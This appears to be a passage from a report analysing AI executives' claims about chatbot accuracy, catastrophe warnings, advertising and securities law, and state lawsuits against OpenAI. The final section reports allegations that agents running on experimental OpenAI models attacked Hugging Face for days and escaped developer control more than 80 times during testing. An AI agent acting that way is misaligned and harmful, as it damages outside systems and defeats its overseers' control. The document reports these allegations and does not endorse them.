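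Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more careful comparison in May 2025. He told TechCrunch that it depends on how you measure it, but that models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". TechCrunch's headline included only the claim that models hallucinate less. Some later results support that claim. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues used, for example, the top five models did better than people on a single try. But the surprising errors matter more to customers, who know roughly what a shop assistant gets wrong and won't expect a fluent reply to contain an invented returns address.

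Several executives also predicted that hallucination would soon be solved. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In 2025 the EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of replies from four assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, which Suleyman was running by then.

Altman told an audience in Delhi, also in June 2023, that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. The first part has some support, since later models invented far fewer case citations than GPT-3.5 did. The second part was wrong, since Altman was still talking about the problem on the podcast two years later. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that developers could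 solve the problem by making a model look up every answer. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested that spring looked things up but still hallucinated often. By November Huang thought it would take several years to get answers that people could largely trust.

A merchant who believes such forecasts might sign a long contract for an assistant and skip the audits, assuming the errors will disappear. Executives can reply that a forecast is only an opinion about the future and that everyone expects company bosses to be optimistic. This is a better defence of Suleyman's tweet, which didn't promote a particular product, than of Altman's phrase, which described a product on the day it was released.

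### Advice not to trust the output

Altman's podcast remark is consistent with his other public statements. In December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, he tweeted that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important, and in Delhi he said that he probably trusted its answers less than anyone else on Earth. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC in November 2025 that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. Google launched Gemini 3 on the day the BBC published the interview and advertised the model's "PhD-level reasoning".

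This kind of caution is accurate, but the people who need it may never hear it. Suppose 50,000 people see the shop's advertisement for "expert help in seconds", and only 500 of them also hear its founder admit on a podcast that the assistant is sometimes wrong. Even those 500 don't learn whether it gets one reply in ten wrong or one in 1,000.

The advice also leaves the checking to users. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, responded to Pichai's interview by urging Google to take more responsibility for accuracy instead of passing it on to consumers.

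Users would be worse informed if executives said nothing about errors. News organisations reported Pichai's remark widely, and it probably reached many people who have never read Google's terms of use. Problems arise when a company treats the interview as a substitute for a warning in the advertisement or next to the reply.

### Warnings of catastrophe

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.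 They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Critics have long suspected that such warnings also serve as advertising. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and magnifies a company's claims about its own technology. A model can do very difficult work and still be unreliable at easy work, as the results on consistency showed. A warning that software is powerful enough to threaten civilisation could therefore mislead a customer into trusting it to work out a return deadline.

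A second complaint is that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from harms that existing systems already cause, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in March 2023. Later that year, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with freely available models.

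Altman's record doesn't fit very well with the theory that warnings about AI risk are advertising. The Florida Attorney General quotes a blog post from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded and almost eight years before ChatGPT, in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Some of the more recent warnings have also come with sacrifices. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A company that wanted only publicity could have got it without pausing training.

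A sincere warning can also help sales. Altman and Brockman's proposal would restrain OpenAI's future products, but today's buyers also learn from it that the company expects to build systems far more capable than people. Neither the proposed restraint nor that expectation helps a user estimate how often the current product is wrong.

### What experiments have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested how an executive's real statement changes people's reliance on a product. In the few studies that come close, researchers varied how they described an AI system to participants.

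Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people work with what they believed was a chatbot. A person secretly controlled it, so its abilities were the same for everyone, but the researchers described it to participants by comparing it to characters of varying competence. People led to expect less competence rated it higher afterwards and were more willing to use it. In a separate study, people who had not yet tried the system were more attracted by descriptions that suggested competence. This suggests that describing a product as "Ph.D. level experts" would attract new users and then disappoint them. But disappointment protects users only from errors they notice, and a wrong but plausible deadline is hard to spot.

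Describing a chatbot differently can also change how people see the same replies. In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told some of their 310 participants that a mental health chatbot was caring, some that it was manipulative and others that it had no motives. Participants who were told it was caring found it more trustworthy and more effective.

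Negative descriptions of an AI may affect users less than positive ones. In *AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) told participants that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance at recognising letters, although no AI was involved. Participants expected to do well with the supposed AI whichever description they were given. If the same holds for chatbots, an executive's "don't trust it" will reduce reliance less than praise increases it. Recognising letters is very different from asking a chatbot about a refund, though, so the study is only a reason to doubt that caution cancels out praise.

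Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction more directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, showing news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments didn't measure concern about wrong answers from chatbots, and a single headline has less influence than years of coverage. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one AI risk at a time.

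### Fact, opinion and puffery

In US law, opinions fall between factual claims and puffery. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. A forecast is therefore not deceptive just because it turns out wrong.

| Statement | Likely category | What a court could examine |
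|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks (OpenAI, 2025) | Fact | The test results, and whether the tasks resemble real ones |
| Models "probably hallucinate less than humans" (Amodei, 2025) | Opinion | Whether Amodei believed it and had some basis |
| Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" (Suleyman, 2023) | Forecast | What Suleyman believed and knew in 2023 |
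| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Altman, 2025) | Disputed | Whether buyers take it as a comparison with real experts |

OpenAI could argue that nobody takes the last phrase literally, since nobody can carry an expert in a pocket. But a doctorate is a definite level of knowledge, and developers regularly test models on questions written by people who hold one. When the FTC acted against DoNotPay, it didn't treat the company's phrase "the world's first robot lawyer" as an empty boast.

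Context can also turn a boast into a factual claim. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was an opinion when it stood alone, but became a misleading factual claim once Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with a competitor's. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it had not proved that the claim affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "Ph.D. level" becomes more like a factual claim when a company presents it next to test scores.

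An interview may also not count as advertising. The US Constitution protects contributions to public debate more strongly than sales pitches. In 2002, California's Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike*, a case about Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. It held that a business's factual statements about its own products or operations are commercial speech when they are meant to promote sales, even in a press release or a letter. The parties settled before a trial could establish whether Nike's statements were false. Under the court's test, Altman's views on extinction would probably be protected opinion, while a remark about ChatGPT's accuracy at a product launch would probably be commercial speech.

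### What companies tell investors

US regulations require companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky, so leaving out a major risk can itself break the law. Interviews have no required topics, so an executive can spend an hour discussing the risk of human extinction without mentioning that the company's product may give wrong tax advice.

The consequences of a mistake are also harsher. A company can be liable to investors for an important false statement in the registration statement for a share sale, even if nobody meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in such a document can also mislead. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If the shop offered shares and wrote "we believe our assistant is highly accurate", investors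 could reasonably assume that someone had audited the assistant.

Securities law forbids misleading investors in any setting, including interviews. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Elon Musk over a tweet about taking Tesla private. But investors who sue over such remarks generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

The SEC has already applied these rules to claims about AI reliability. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company had claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The difference would have mattered a great deal to an investor estimating labour costs, though a restaurant customer would hardly have noticed it.

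A warning to investors, like the notice "replies may contain mistakes", can mislead by presenting a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed. Alphabet had warned investors that privacy failures might happen but had not disclosed one that it had allegedly already found. A company runs a similar risk if it tells investors its assistant "could" give wrong answers after an audit has found 2,600 a month. These rules protect people who buy the company's shares, so they don't give the assistant's users a claim.

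### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. Most of the suit concerns children, violence and self-harm, but Uthmeier also alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as capable of complex tasks while knowing that it often gives inaccurate information. Florida's consumer protection act has a deception test much like the FTC's, and a willful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

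The advertisements at issue show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre family farm, pricing products for a tamale business, diagnosing mechanical problems and helping people fix cars. OpenAI also suggested in social media posts that people use it to manage healthcare. The attorney general says these advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong or make things up, and treats the Ph.D. quotation as part of the same marketing.

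To show that the product is "shockingly unreliable", the attorney general cites evidence of very different quality:

- **The EBU and BBC study.** The suit treats the 45% figure as a rate of errors and misrepresentation. That figure also counts replies with poor sourcing, and ChatGPT did better than the average of the four assistants.
- **The medical trial by Bean and colleagues.** The attorney general argues that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves. The models were much better at naming conditions on their own than people were with their help, but the advertisements are aimed at ordinary users, so the results those users get are the relevant ones.
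- **47,000 ChatGPT conversations that the *Washington Post* analysed.** The suit quotes three false conspiracy claims from them. Three quotations can't establish an error rate, and the newspaper had used conversations that people chose to share publicly.
- **Invented court cases.** Courts fined lawyers in California, New York and Florida $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 after they relied on ChatGPT.
- **Tax advice.** ChatGPT confidently told a user, "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant).

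The lawyers' cases come closest to what Florida has to prove, because they show that even professionals believed false answers. OpenAI could use the same cases in its defense, since the courts punished the lawyers for failing to check. The evidence as a whole shows that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which OpenAI has never denied. There is much less evidence of what people understood from the advertisements. A survey of viewers would help, although the legal test is only whether a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled.

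Altman's caution could help either side. OpenAI could cite the podcast and the line under the chat box as proof that it was open about errors. Florida could cite the podcast as proof that Altman knew about the errors while the company ran advertisements that left them out.

OpenAI's first public replies dealt with other parts of the suit. NBC News' *USA* (2026) quotes a statement about children and teenagers. WZID's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks* reports OpenAI's response about two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had used ChatGPT. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support.

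So far, the courts have addressed where Florida's suit against OpenAI should be heard. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By 10 September, a federal judge had sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

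On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. According to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

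The motion relies heavily on the industry's own warnings. It quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote when he joined OpenAI's board in September that there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. It also cites an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI workers, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Uthmeier's office argues that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

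If courts accept that argument and treat a frank warning as an admission, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving warnings, and the public will lose information about risk. Courts could reduce this problem by using warnings only to show what a company knew, and requiring separate evidence that its product or advertising broke the law.

### The other state suits

Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the states sued under their consumer protection laws, mainly alleging harm to children and deception of adults. Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers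 who use it do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity.

California sued OpenAI in November over how it tests its models, not over wrong answers to customers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

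California's claim may be easier to prove than Florida's claim about reliability. Nobody can say exactly how many errors a "Ph.D. level" expert may make, but a company's logs can show whether anyone was monitoring a test and whether the test environment was connected to the internet. California's suit also relies on the state's unfair competition law, one of the laws at issue in the Nike case, so OpenAI can't assume that a statement about its safety practices is exempt because it appeared outside an advertisement.
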